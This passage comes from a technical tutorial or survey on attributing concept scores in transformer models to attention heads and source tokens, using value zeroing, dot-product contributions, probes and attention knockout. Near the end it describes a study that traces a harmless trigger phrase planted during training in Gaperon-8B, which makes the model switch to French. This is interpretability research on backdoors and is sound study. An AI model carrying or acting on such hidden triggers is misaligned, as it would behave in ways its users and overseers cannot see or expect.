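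In the middle and later layers of BERT-base, the ratio was 19 to 30% for masked words and 15 to 20% for tokens overall. A higher ratio for masked words is expected, because BERT has to predict them from their surroundings. In the two larger BERT models, common words also took in relatively more from their context than rare ones. The smaller models showed no correlation or the opposite one.

A concept can come entirely from context even when the ratio is low. Suppose the colon's own state has length 10 and no component along $d$. Head A adds a vector of length at most 0.07 + 0.80 + 0.30 = 1.17, so other tokens account for at most about a tenth of the new state by this measure, even though they supply all of its negative sentiment.

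### Zeroing a value vector

Value zeroing, which Mohebbi and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures how much a source token affects a layer's output at a target token. It sets the source's value vector to zero in every head of the layer, leaves the attention weights unchanged, and recomputes the layer's output at the target, including the MLP. The source's score is the cosine distance between the old and new outputs. Repeating this for every source gives a map that looks like an attention heatmap.

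Zeroing the start token's value in head A leaves the attention weights fixed, so the head's contribution to the concept score doesn't change. Blocking attention to that token would more than triple the contribution.

Value zeroing accounts for the direction of the removed vector relative to the rest of the state, and for how the MLP's output changes without that vector. Mohebbi and colleagues reported that it did better than the other measures they compared on encoder models. They checked the scores against words marked as relevant by linguistic rules, used probes of the internal states, and tested how faithfully the scores reflected the model's behaviour.

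*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes the method as computationally heavy because it needs a new calculation for each source. The extra computation hardly matters for a twelve-token example, but it grows quickly with long prompts. Weighted lengths need only the vectors from a single run. Both measures also apply to the whole state, so a large cosine distance at the colon could come from losing a word's grammatical role as easily as from losing its sentiment.

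### Tests on recent decoder models

BERT and the translation model are small and old, and neither works like a current chat model. The best evidence on newer models comes from Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, who compared measures on Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. They tested raw attention weights, weighted lengths, weighted lengths divided by the length of the layer's attention output, and a new measure that also uses direction. For one head, with $o_i$ as the combined output of all heads in the layer, the new measure is

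$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\, \frac{\lVert v_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert}\, \cos(o_i, v_j).$$

Each value is the share of the layer's output that one head takes from one source, measured along the direction of that output. The values add up to 1 over all heads and sources, but some can be negative. The comparison used absolute values, so a vector pointing against the output counted as much as one pointing along it.

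Cunningham and Muça Cirone scored each token by averaging a measure over all the positions that could attend to it. They then set the transformed values of the highest-scoring tokens to zero, layer by layer, and recorded how much worse the model predicted the text. They repeated this with the lowest-scoring tokens. If the measure is good, removing the highest-scoring tokens should worsen predictions much more than removing the lowest-scoring ones, which should have little effect. The texts were grade-school maths problems and educational web pages of up to 512 tokens. They did not remove attention sinks, because doing so hurts predictions badly and would have put attention weights and weighted lengths at a disadvantage.

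Raw weights did worst, weighted lengths did better, and the measure with direction did best for every model, dataset and removal rate. Dividing by the output's length helped only slightly, while adding direction improved results the most. On multiple-choice and reading tasks with Llama-3.1-8B, the measure with direction also allowed more tokens to be removed before accuracy fell.

So length does improve on raw weights in modern decoders, but it leaves out the cosine, which is the more important correction. A regression on Llama-3.1-8B is consistent with this. For tokens after the first, attention weights alone explained 45% of the variance in $c_{ij}$. Multiplying them by relative length raised this to 58%, and multiplying them by the cosine instead raised it to 83%. Because $c_{ij}$ is by definition the product of all three factors, these percentages describe which factors vary most and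 can't show that the formula is right. The evidence for the formula is the removal test.

Even that test doesn't settle how to weigh attention when tracing a concept. It removes a token's values for every later position and measures general prediction, while tracing concerns one target and one property. The direction that helped was also the direction of the layer's own output, which may be nearly perpendicular to $d$.

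### What length cannot show

A vector's length doesn't show whether the vector raises or lowers the concept score. If the transformed value at the comma pointed in the opposite direction, its dot product with $d$ would be −2.5, and head A would lower the concept score by 0.15 instead of raising it by 0.35. The weighted lengths would still be 0.07, 0.80 and 0.30.

The lengths are also the same for every concept, so they would rank "dreadful" first whether the concept is negative sentiment, grammatical number or English text. In *Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction*, Zhu, Wulff and colleagues (2024) faced this problem with a vision transformer that chooses driving actions, such as slowing down or turning left. Attention weighted by length doesn't distinguish between these actions, so they multiplied it by the gradient of the chosen action with respect to the attention weights.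 For a concept score, the corresponding step is to project onto $d$.

Because $d$ has length 1, a source's weighted length is still an upper limit on how much it can change the concept score through a head. The start token, for example, can add or remove at most 0.07 through head A, whatever the concept. It is therefore reasonable to discard sources with small weighted lengths before looking more closely, unless there are many whose effects could add up. Weighted length doesn't show which of the remaining sources supplied the concept.

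Large contributions can also cancel. If a head takes a vector of length 0.80 from one token and the exact opposite from another, both tokens rank high but the head adds nothing. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found a milder form of this in Llama-3.1-8B. The first token's transformed value had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 with those of later tokens, while the later ones had about 0.2 with each other. Head outputs were therefore shortest when the first token received much of the weight but not all of it. Predictions became steadily worse when Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank the first token's value vectors towards zero in most layers, so even these short vectors matter. That doesn't prove that the cancellation itself helps, because later layers may depend on these vectors in other ways.

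A quick check for cancellation between sources is to compare the length of a head's actual output with the sum of its weighted lengths. For head A, the sum is 1.17, and the weighted lengths alone allow an output length anywhere from 0.43 to 1.17. If the output is much shorter than the sum, the sources are cancelling each other, though not necessarily along $d$.

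## Splitting a concept's score by head and source token

To measure how much of a concept a head moved, we can multiply the attention weight by the transformed value's dot product with $d$ instead of by its length. For head $h$, source position $j$ and target position $i$, this gives the source contribution:

$$c^h_{ij} = \alpha^h_{ij}\,(v^h_j \cdot d).$$

In head A, this measure puts the comma first, whereas attention weight puts the start token first and weighted length puts "dreadful" first:

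| Source position | Attention weight | Weighted length | Source contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0 |
| "dreadful" | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Comma after "dreadful" | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Only the source contributions sum to the 0.35 that head A adds to the concept score, and only they would be negative for a token that lowered the score.

### The calculation step by step

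The whole calculation takes one run of the model.

1. Choose the direction $d$, the target position $i$, and the layer $L$ after which to read the score.
2. Run the model on the text. In every layer up to $L$, store each head's attention weights from the target and its raw value vectors $W_V x_j$. Store the MLP outputs at the target, the target's embedding and the final state $x_i^L$ as well.
3. For each head, compute $W_O^\top d$, which has only $k$ entries. Its dot product with the raw value vector at $j$ equals $v_j \cdot d$, so there is no need to compute the full transformed values.
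4. Multiply each result by the attention weight. This gives a table with a row for every head and a column for every source position.
5. Take the dot product of $d$ with each MLP output, with the target's embedding, and with any bias that the attention layers add.
6. Add up all the terms and compare the total with $x_i^L \cdot d$.

The two numbers in the last step should agree, because the state is the sum of everything that the model has added at that position:

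$$x_i^L \cdot d = e_i \cdot d + \sum_{\ell \le L} \Big( \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} c^{\ell,h}_{ij} + \text{MLP}_i^{\ell} \cdot d + b^{\ell} \cdot d \Big).$$

Here $e_i$ is the target's embedding, including a position vector if the model adds one, and $b^{\ell}$ is the attention bias of layer $\ell$, which many recent models don't have.

Suppose the concept score at the colon is 0.60 a few layers after head A. The full account might look like this:

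| Term | Amount added to the score |
|---|---|
| Head A, from "dreadful" | 0.10 |
| Head A, from the comma | 0.25 |
| Other heads, from earlier tokens | 0.13 |
| Other heads, from the colon itself | 0.02 |
| MLPs at the colon | 0.12 |
| The colon's embedding | 0 |
| Biases | −0.02 |
| Total | 0.60 |

Models usually compute with 16-bit numbers, so rounding leaves a small gap between the total and the score. A larger gap points to a mistake, such as a forgotten bias or a state from the wrong layer. The check tests only whether the split was computed correctly. A random direction would also pass, so passing is not evidence that $d$ represents negative sentiment.

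Earlier tokens supplied 0.48 of the score directly through attention. The 0.12 from the MLPs has no source token, although the MLPs may have computed it from information the heads moved from earlier tokens. If an MLP builds a concept out of separate facts, as could happen with the Tylenol doses, its term may be large, in which case a ranking of source tokens will miss most of the explanation.

In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) also split an MLP's output by head and token. They pass each head's contribution through the MLP separately, using the normalisation scale and gate values from the original run. The gate is the nonlinear part of a modern MLP, so the pieces only approximately add up to the real output. It seems safer to keep the exact MLP terms in the main account and treat such a split as a separate estimate.

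### What the head reads at the source

The comma's contribution doesn't show whether the comma itself already represented negative sentiment. Moving the matrices to the other side of the dot product gives

$$v_j \cdot d = x_j \cdot (W_V^\top W_O^\top d).$$

The vector in parentheses is the direction that the head reads at the source when it writes along $d$. If this direction is close to $d$, the head mostly copies the concept. If not, the head may turn something else, such as a complaint, into negative sentiment.

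We can separate the two by splitting the source state into its part along $d$ and the rest:

$$v_j \cdot d = \lambda\,(x_j \cdot d) + \text{rest}, \qquad \lambda = d \cdot (W_O W_V d).$$

Suppose the comma's normalised state has a score of 4 and head A has $\lambda = 0.5$. Copying then accounts for 2.0 of the comma's 2.5, and other information at the comma accounts for the remaining 0.5. Multiplying by the attention weight of 0.1 gives a contribution of 0.20 from copied sentiment and 0.05 from the other information. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) uses a similar split to define heads that attend according to a concept direction and write back along it, and finds such heads for every concept and model it covers.

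The copied part is meaningful only if $d$ also represents the concept in the earlier layer where the head reads. If the direction has changed between layers, measuring the concept in the source state requires a direction from that state's own layer.

### Probe weights or a difference of means

Researchers often take $d$ from a difference of mean states or from the weight vector of a linear probe, a classifier that predicts from a state whether the concept is present. We scale either vector to unit length. The probe's bias is the same for every text, so it doesn't come from any source token.

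The difference-of-means direction and the probe direction can give different rankings. Suppose the first entry of a state measures negative sentiment plus formality, and the second measures formality alone. If the negative and positive texts are equally formal on average, their means differ only in the first entry, so the difference-of-means direction is (1, 0). A probe can separate the texts better by subtracting the second entry from the first, which leaves only sentiment. Its direction is then (1, −1)/√2.

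Suppose a head moves one unit of formality from "she said" and adds (1, 1) to the state. Along the difference of means, "she said" appears to contribute sentiment, while along the probe's direction it contributes nothing. But the probe's direction gives a contribution of −0.71 for a head that adds only (0, 1), even though that head moves no sentiment.

The probe's weights are the natural choice for explaining a particular probe, such as one that monitors a model for toxic content. For a general claim about where sentiment came from, I would want the same tokens to rank near the top with both directions.

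The results also depend on the layer at which the score is read. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness at every layer of two small models. They traced each concept at the layer where the average score of texts with the concept rose most from the previous layer. In Gemma-2-2B, this was layer 22 for toxicity and layer 14 for truthfulness. Choosing the layer this way is a reasonable default, since reading the score much earlier would miss the heads that contribute most of it.

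Palit and colleagues also removed from each direction the part it shared with the directions before it. This prevents one concept's score from rising just because its direction overlaps with another's. But the first direction in the list keeps the whole overlap, so the contributions depend on the order of the concepts. After this step, the absolute cosine similarity between any two directions was at most 0.069. They take this as evidence that the model keeps the concepts apart, but removing the overlap would make the similarities small whether or not the model does.

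### Freezing the normalisation scale

The formula for source contributions already uses the normalised states that the heads take as input, so it needs no approximation at the source. Normalisation requires care in three other situations.

If the direction $d$ comes from normalised states, as with a probe that reads the state after the last normalisation, each term must go through that normalisation with the divisor from the run. With RMSNorm, this means multiplying $d$ by the learned scale, entry by entry, and dividing every contribution by the divisor. The divisor doesn't affect the ranking of sources for one target, but it does affect comparisons between texts. For example, a contribution of 0.60 becomes 0.30 with a divisor of 2 and 0.20 with a divisor of 3.

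Some models, including Gemma 3, also normalise the attention output before adding it to the residual stream. Each transformed value then needs the same rescaling, or the sum check will fail.

The last situation is splitting the source state itself into what earlier components added to it. The divisor at the source depends on all of those components, so the split has to hold it constant.

With the scale frozen, the terms add up exactly to the score from the original run, but they only approximate how removing one of them would change the score.

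### Baselines and contrasting prompts

The average state of ordinary text may have a positive or negative concept score, so a score of zero doesn't necessarily mean that the concept is absent. A head may also add roughly the same amount to the score on every text. To find what is specific to one text, we have to subtract a baseline.

Suppose head A adds 0.15 to the concept score on an average neutral text, so that its excess on the example is 0.20. The weights add up to 1, so we can spread the baseline $m$ over the sources:

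$$\sum_j \alpha_j (v_j \cdot d) - m = \sum_j \alpha_j (v_j \cdot d - m).$$

The start token now contributes 0.70 × (0 − 0.15) = −0.105, "dreadful" contributes 0.07 and the comma contributes 0.235. The start token's contribution has become negative although nothing in the model has changed. Spreading the baseline is a convention, and we could instead list −0.15 as a separate term and keep the original contributions. Any bias in the raw values raises the same issue. Listing constants separately makes it easier to see what each token contributed.

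Another option is to run the model on a contrasting prompt and subtract its contributions position by position. The prompt "The film was delightful, she said. Her mood:" would work if "delightful" is also one token. Suppose head A has the same attention weights on this prompt, but the dot products are 0.3 at the adjective and −2.0 at the comma:

| Source position | "dreadful" prompt | "delightful" prompt | Difference |
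|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adjective | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Comma after the adjective | 0.25 | −0.20 | 0.45 |
| Total from head A | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.49 |

More than half of the contribution from "dreadful" also appears with "delightful", so that part can't be due to the difference in sentiment. Perhaps $d$ also responds a little to strong adjectives in general. Almost all of the difference between the prompts comes through the comma.

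In a real model the attention weights would usually change too. Writing $s_j$ for $v_j \cdot d$ and marking values from the contrasting prompt with a prime, we can divide the difference exactly:

$$\alpha_j s_j - \alpha'_j s'_j = \frac{\alpha_j + \alpha'_j}{2}(s_j - s'_j) + \frac{s_j + s'_j}{2}(\alpha_j - \alpha'_j).$$

A source token's contribution to the score can differ between two prompts because the token carries different information or because the head gives it a different attention weight. A contrasting prompt is most useful if it differs only in the concept. Comparing "dreadful" with "fine", for example, would mix negative sentiment with intensity.

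### Grouping tokens into spans

Source tokens' contributions add up, so the contribution of a multi-token word, a sentence or a document is the sum over its tokens. But large contributions of opposite sign can cancel in the sum, and a long span may have a large total just because it contains many tokens.

In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) look for heads that draw an answer from one relevant passage in a long text. Their direction is the output vector for the correct answer's token, so they trace a word's score instead of a concept's, but the formula is the same. To correct for length, they score each head by the passage's total contribution minus the average contribution of an equally long stretch of the rest of the text.

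They illustrate this with invented numbers for a text of 3,000 tokens. The 12 tokens of the relevant passage together contribute 4.7 to the answer's score through one head. The other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3, or about 0.23 per 12 tokens, and subtracting this from 4.7 gives the head a score of about 4.47. The head therefore draws far more from the passage than from a typical stretch of the same length. But its score doesn't show that the passage supplied most of what the head added, since the rest of the text supplied about twelve times as much. The plain totals are the right comparison for finding which part of a text supplied a concept.

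Gema and colleagues also tested whether the dot product improves on raw attention. They ranked heads by the score above and, separately, by the same score computed from attention weights alone. They then disabled the highest-ranked heads and used ROUGE-L to measure the text overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones. Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 with all heads working. Disabling the top 50 heads lowered this to 0.000 with the dot-product ranking and 0.148 with the attention-only ranking. For Qwen3-32B, the corresponding scores were 0.077 and 0.346.

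The dot product also did better on Gemma-3-12B, and the two rankings were about equally good on two other models. Attention alone did better on Gemma-3-27B, where disabling 20 heads left a score of 0.118 with the attention ranking and 0.369 with the dot product. So the evidence favours the dot product, though not for every model. It applies only to choosing heads, not to ranking tokens within a head.

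In another test, they disabled the heads that drew their contributions mostly from outside the relevant passage. This had little effect on the answers, even though these heads also added to the correct answer's score. They conclude that the source of a contribution matters as well as its size. But they disabled each head by making it attend about equally to all positions. A head that had collected small contributions from across the text might lose little from this, so the test probably understates the importance of such heads.

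Many studies compute only half of the split. For example, work on the direction behind refusals in chat models split the score by head, projecting each head's output onto that direction, but used raw attention weights to judge which part of the prompt those outputs came from.

### Direct feature attribution by source position

The direction can also be learned without labelled examples. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) split scores for directions learned by a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns a large set of directions, called features, and rewrites each vector as a sum of only a few of them. They trained theirs on the outputs of attention layers, taken just before the output matrix. At that stage each head $h$ has computed $z_h$, the weighted average of its raw value vectors, and the autoencoder's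 input is the $z_h$ of all heads joined end to end.

Leaving out biases, a feature's activation before a final threshold is the dot product of this long vector with a learned vector $w$. Cutting $w$ into one piece $w_h$ per head splits the activation by head, and writing out the weighted averages splits it by source position:

$$f = \sum_h w_h \cdot z_h = \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} \alpha^h_{ij}\,\big(w_h \cdot W_V^h x_j\big).$$

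Kissane and colleagues call the two versions direct feature attribution (DFA) by head and by source position. The piece $w_h$ corresponds to $W_O^\top d$ in the procedure above. Setting $w_h = W_O^\top d$ in the formula for every head in a layer gives that layer's source contributions.

The feature describes the output of one attention layer, so the split has no terms for MLPs, the target's embedding or other layers. The threshold sets negative activations to zero, so tokens can have nonzero contributions even when the feature is off. The split of one feature is exact, but the features together only approximate the layer's output, so they miss some of what the heads moved. In layer 10 of GPT-2 small, replacing the real output with the autoencoder's version kept 85% of that output's benefit to the model's predictions.

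One of their examples uses the text "So Dave is a really good friend isn't" and the most active feature in layer 10 of GPT-2 small at the last token, "'t". The largest contributions come from "is" (0.52) and "friend" (0.31), followed by "Dave" (0.11). The start token contributes −0.27, and the remaining tokens each contribute between −0.05 and 0. Unlike in head A, the start token, often an attention sink, can noticeably lower a score in a real model. When they repeated the split further back, a method they call recursive DFA, they found that "is" had passed on information about Dave, so its high value doesn't mean that the information began there.

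Kissane and colleagues describe the split by source token as depending on frozen attention. If the attention weights are held fixed at their values from a run, a head's output is linear in its value vectors, so the source tokens' contributions add up exactly to that output. But changing a source token's state can also change the attention weights.

Suppose an edit to the comma's state doubled its dot product from 2.5 to 5.0. With the attention weights frozen, the comma's contribution through head A would double to 0.50. But the edit might also strengthen the comma's match with the colon. If it doubled the comma's exponential in the softmax, the comma's weight would rise from 0.10 to 0.18, and its contribution would rise to 0.91.

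### TokenScore

Popovič and Färber apply the split to a probe that detects relations between people or things, such as a parent and a child or a bridge and the river it crosses. They tested four instruction-tuned models: Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. The sentences came from the validation set of FewRel, which has 700 examples of each of 16 relation types.

Each prompt gave the model a sentence with both names blanked out and asked it to write the completed sentence. The probe read the model's internal values just before the second name. In one example, the model had written that a woman was the wife of the actor Jackie Shroff and mother of someone, but had not yet written the name Tiger Shroff. The probe had to detect the relation "child" between the two men. Because the prompt already contained the rest of the sentence, the model could also use the words after the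 second name.

The probe doesn't read the residual stream. Its inputs are single entries of the vectors that individual heads add, with up to 3,000 entries selected per relation type. Let input $m$ be entry $r_m$ of the output of head $h_m$. The probe multiplies each input by a learned weight to compute a score for every relation, and predicts the relation $\hat c$ with the highest score. To explain the prediction, Popovič and Färber compare its weights with a mixture of the weights for the other relations:

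$$\Delta W = W_{\hat c} - \sum_{c \ne \hat c} \pi_c W_c .$$

The shares $\pi_c$ come from a softmax over the other relations' scores, so the closest competitor counts most. The TokenScore of source $j$ is then

$$\text{TokenScore}(j) = \sum_m \Delta W_m \big[\alpha^{h_m}_{ij}\, v^{h_m}_j\big]_{r_m},$$

where the square brackets with the subscript $r_m$ pick out one entry of the vector. Adding over sources instead, and keeping the inputs from each head together, gives the HeadScore:

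$$\text{HeadScore}(h) = \sum_{m:\,h_m = h} \Delta W_m \big[\text{head}^{h}_i\big]_{r_m}.$$

This is the source contribution, except that each head has its own direction $d_h$, formed from the entries of $\Delta W$ that belong to that head, instead of sharing a single $d$. The directions also change with the prediction and its closest competitors. The TokenScores of all tokens add up to the probe's margin for its prediction over the mixture, excluding the probe's biases. They don't add up to the concept score of any state.

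In the main test the probe had to choose among five relation types after training on five examples of each, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| What the probe could read | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State at the attention layer, not split by head | 83.65 | 86.61 | 86.79 | 75.06 |
| Each head's output | 90.26 | 91.06 | 91.09 | 89.66 |
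| Each head's output from the subject's last token only | 64.96 | 65.21 | 64.59 | 65.29 |
| The same, added up over heads | 59.64 | 60.16 | 59.85 | 59.58 |

Splitting the state by head helped in all four models, and the best accuracy was 91.09%. But the advantage depends on having enough training examples. With only one per relation, the split inputs reached 38 to 43%, compared with 59 to 66% for the unsplit state.

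Accuracy fell to about 60–65% when the probe could use only what the heads had moved from the last token of the subject's name. Earlier studies had found that models gather information about a subject at that token. The drop suggests that much of the information about the relation comes from other words, but the dataset's labels may explain part of the drop. For example, in a sentence that gives "World Serpent" as another name for Jörmungandr, the dataset marks "World Serpent" as the subject, but the highest TokenScores fall on "Jörmungandr". Computing contributions for all tokens is therefore better than choosing the source in advance.

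Popovič and Färber also gave the probe a harder test with all 16 relation types. The average F1 score ranged from 66.81% to 72.13% across the four models. In Llama-3.1-8B, F1 was 99.24% for the constellation an object belongs to and 39.76% for "part of". The probe was usually more precise for relations where a few heads accounted for most of the total HeadScore, counting positive and negative scores alike. This correlation across relation types describes the trained probe and doesn't show that the language model itself handles those relations with fewer heads.

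They then used TokenScore to examine the probe's errors. In a sentence about a bridge, the score was high for "crosses", which expresses the relation, but also for "bridge", which only tends to appear with it. To test whether such words misled the probe, they measured how characteristic each word was of a relation in the training examples and compared this with its TokenScore. The average rank correlation was only 0.095 to 0.115. Between 5.3% and 7.7% of the errors met a strict definition of relying on characteristic words. This definition required a correlation of at least 0.30 and at least half of the positive TokenScore on such words.

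They conclude that word cues may contribute to the probe's decisions but don't determine most of them. I find this plausible but not well established. With five training examples per relation, the list of characteristic words is short, and it would miss "bridge" if none of those examples contained it. Nearly half of the positive TokenScore fell on characteristic words, and they don't report how much would fall there by chance. They also didn't remove the words to see whether the predictions changed.

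Popovič and Färber warn that these scores explain the probe's decision, not the language model's computation. A high TokenScore for "bridge" means that the probe used information that heads moved from "bridge". The model might not use that information when it writes the next name.

An experiment by Palit and colleagues suggests that this gap can be large. They replaced the MLPs with a network that represents the MLPs' computation as a sum of sparse features, then looked for the features that contribute to a concept score and those that contribute to the next token. For toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, removing the features that mattered only for the concept lowered the average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. When they instead removed the features that mattered only for the next token, that token changed every time, but the average score was still 101.8.

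The separation results partly from choosing features that mattered for one and not the other. Removing the features they had in common lowered the toxicity score by 66 and changed the next token in 38% of cases. The separation also doesn't hold for truthfulness in Llama-3.2-1B, where removing the concept-only features left the score at 0.11, so the method hadn't found what produced the score.

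## Blocking attention from chosen tokens and measuring the concept

The comma contributes 0.25 to the concept score through head A, but we can't infer from this figure how negative the colon's state would have been without head A's attention to the comma. To find out, we can block that attention, run the model again and measure how far the concept score falls. This method is called attention knockout, and Geva and colleagues used it to study how models recall facts.

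### The procedure

A knockout compares an ordinary run with an altered one.

1. Choose the direction $d$, the target position $i$ and the layer $L$ after which to read the score. Record the score from an ordinary run.
2. Choose the source positions to block, such as the comma alone, or "dreadful" and the comma together.
3. Choose which positions may no longer attend to those sources. Blocking only the colon tests what the colon reads directly. Blocking every position after the source also stops relay tokens from collecting the concept.
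4. Choose the heads and layers. Layers after $L$ can't change the score, so there is no reason to include them.
5. In those heads, replace the raw match $s_{ij}$ of every blocked pair with minus infinity before the softmax.
6. Run the model on the same text, record the new score and subtract it from the old one.

Since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, the blocked source gets a weight of exactly 0, and the softmax spreads all the weight over the remaining positions. The ordinary mask that hides later tokens from earlier ones works the same way. *VLA-Trace* (2026), a study of models that turn images and instructions into actions, instead adds a large negative number to the blocked matches. This has practically the same effect as long as at least one position stays unblocked, because adding the same number to every match would leave the weights unchanged.

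Each combination of sources and heads needs its own run. Testing each head and source separately for the colon in the twelve-token example would take 1,728 runs in GPT-2 small, so it makes sense to compute the source contributions first and test only the largest.

Before blocking anything, it also helps to check that the altered code reproduces the model's normal output. *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) replaced the attention code of a small model called Laya to make its matches editable. With no edits, the new code changed the raw outputs by at most 0.00006 on 48 test items.

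### Concept score and output probability

Most knockout studies record the probability of the next token. To do that in the film example, we would have to choose words such as "sad" or "angry" to stand for negative sentiment. The probability of "sad" could then fall because "furious" has become more likely, even though the colon's state is as negative as before.

The same drop in a word's lead in raw output score can also change its probability by different amounts, depending on the starting probability. Suppose the model is choosing between two words, and a knockout lowers the first word's lead by 1. If that word's probability was 0.50, it falls to 0.27, but if it was 0.99, it falls only to 0.97.

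The concept score can be measured without choosing a word, and it changes in direct proportion to what the components add along $d$. It also excludes anything that happens after layer $L$. But a lower concept score doesn't show that the model would write something different, and the result depends on how well $d$ represents the concept. When the question is about behaviour as well as representation, recording both measures from the same run takes almost no extra computation.

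The size of a drop in the concept score needs a reference point. A drop of 0.24 from a score of 0.60 lowers it by 40%. But if neutral texts average 0.30, the same drop removes 80% of the difference between this text's score and the neutral average.

### Masking before the softmax or zeroing after it

A simpler-looking intervention sets the blocked attention weight to zero after the softmax and leaves the other weights alone. For head A, the two versions give different results:

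| Source blocked | Head A's score after zeroing | Fall | Head A's score after masking | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Start token | 0.35 | 0 | 1.167 | −0.817 |
| "dreadful" | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.313 | 0.038 |
| Comma | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.111 | 0.239 |
| "dreadful" and the comma | 0 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |

Zeroing an attention weight lowers head A's score by exactly that token's source contribution. Masking the comma also removes its contribution of 0.25, but the weight on "dreadful" then grows from 0.20 to 0.222 and adds back 0.011, so the score falls by 0.239.

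As described earlier, masking the start token more than triples the score because the attention weights on the other tokens grow. An attention sink can therefore look like a token that suppresses the concept.

Writing $S$ for head A's total score and $s_j$ for $v_j \cdot d$, the fall from masking source $j$ is

$$\frac{\alpha_j\,(s_j - S)}{1 - \alpha_j}.$$

The fall depends on how $s_j$ compares with the head's weighted average $S$. The dot product for "dreadful" is 0.5, only slightly above the average of 0.35, so masking it lowers the head's score by just 0.038. Masking a source with a positive contribution can even raise the score if its dot product is below the average. The falls also aren't additive. Masking "dreadful" and the comma separately gives falls of 0.038 and 0.239, which sum to 0.277, but masking them together gives a fall of 0.35.

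Zeroing measures what the head would add if it attended as before but received nothing from the source, while masking measures what it would add if it could not attend to the source at all. Masking keeps the weights summing to 1, as they always do in training, whereas zeroing the start token would leave a total of 0.30. For head A alone, zeroing gives no information beyond the source contribution, but it becomes informative once later layers react to the change.

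Geva and colleagues describe value zeroing as effectively the same kind of block as their knockout. That is reasonable when the blocked source has little attention weight, but the two methods can differ greatly when it has a lot, as with head A's start token.

Attention to a token can also be adjusted by degrees instead of blocked completely. *&lt;/think&gt; Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (2026) adds a constant to the raw match with one token. A negative constant weakens the attention and a positive one strengthens it. For head A, subtracting 1 from the comma's match would lower its weight from 0.10 to 0.04 and the head's score from 0.35 to 0.20. Changing the attention gradually can show whether the concept score responds smoothly. As a control, the study applies the same constant to neighbouring tokens.

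### Where the method comes from

Geva and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on short factual prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". For each model, they kept only the prompts it completed correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J. They blocked the last position from attending either to the subject ("Beats Music") or to the other words, and measured the relative change in the probability of the answer. Each time, they blocked attention in all heads across a window of neighbouring layers, nine of the 48 in GPT-2 XL and five of the 28 in GPT-J.

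Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35 to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. So the last position takes in what is being asked about the subject before it takes in information from the subject itself. This order was the same when the subject came after the other words.

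A further test on GPT-2 XL left one subject token visible and blocked attention to the rest. The prediction usually survived if the visible token was the subject's last one. If it was any other subject token, the prediction usually lost 50 to 100% of its probability. The information about a multi-token subject had therefore collected at its last token.

"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" also measured something closer to a concept score. At each layer, it compared the attention output at the last position with the output vector of every word in the vocabulary, and checked whether the best match was the model's final prediction. This happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts in GPT-2 XL. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the figure to 30.2%, and blocking attention to the other words lowered it to 31.5%. The knockout therefore changed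 the attention output at the last position, which a fall in the final probability alone would not establish.

Blocking the first token of the prompt substantially lowered the answer's probability whatever word it was, which complicates these numbers. When Geva and colleagues repeated the experiment with the first token always visible, the largest fall from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the fall from blocking the other words shrank from about 20% to under 5%. They attribute this to a bias towards the first position. Renormalisation is a plausible part of the explanation, since masking a token with a large weight increases every other weight. The two stages remained visible, so their order is a more secure finding than the exact percentages. For a concept score, it is safer to leave the first token visible and test it separately.

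*Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) found a similar dependence on subject tokens in state-space models, which have no softmax attention.

### Erasing stored keys and values

When a model writes text, it usually stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. Erasing a token's stored keys and values is another way to hide it from later tokens. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) used this method on Gaperon-8B, a 32-layer model. During training, the model's developers had planted a harmless trigger, a three-word Latin phrase of nine tokens. If English text ends with the phrase, the model continues in French 98.9% of the time.

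Kulumba and colleagues measured the model's preference for French over English with logits, the output scores before the softmax. They subtracted the average logit of a set of English tokens from that of a set of French tokens. The median difference was 5.5 with the trigger and −0.7 without it.

They set the keys and values of the trigger's tokens to zero in three ways. Erasing them in one layer at a time identified two critical layers, 0 and 17. Erasing them in layer 0 and then adding later layers one after another kept the difference strongly negative from the start. When they instead started at the last layer and worked backwards, erasing only in late layers had no effect, but the preference for French weakened gradually as the erasure reached back to layer 17. They conclude that by this layer the model has read the trigger and written the information into the residual stream.

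Blocking attention in progressively more layers shows whether the later layers can still supply the concept if the sweep starts at the first layer, and whether the early layers are enough if it starts at the last. In the film example, if the score persisted when the late layers were blocked but not when the early ones were, that would mean the colon received its sentiment in the early layers.

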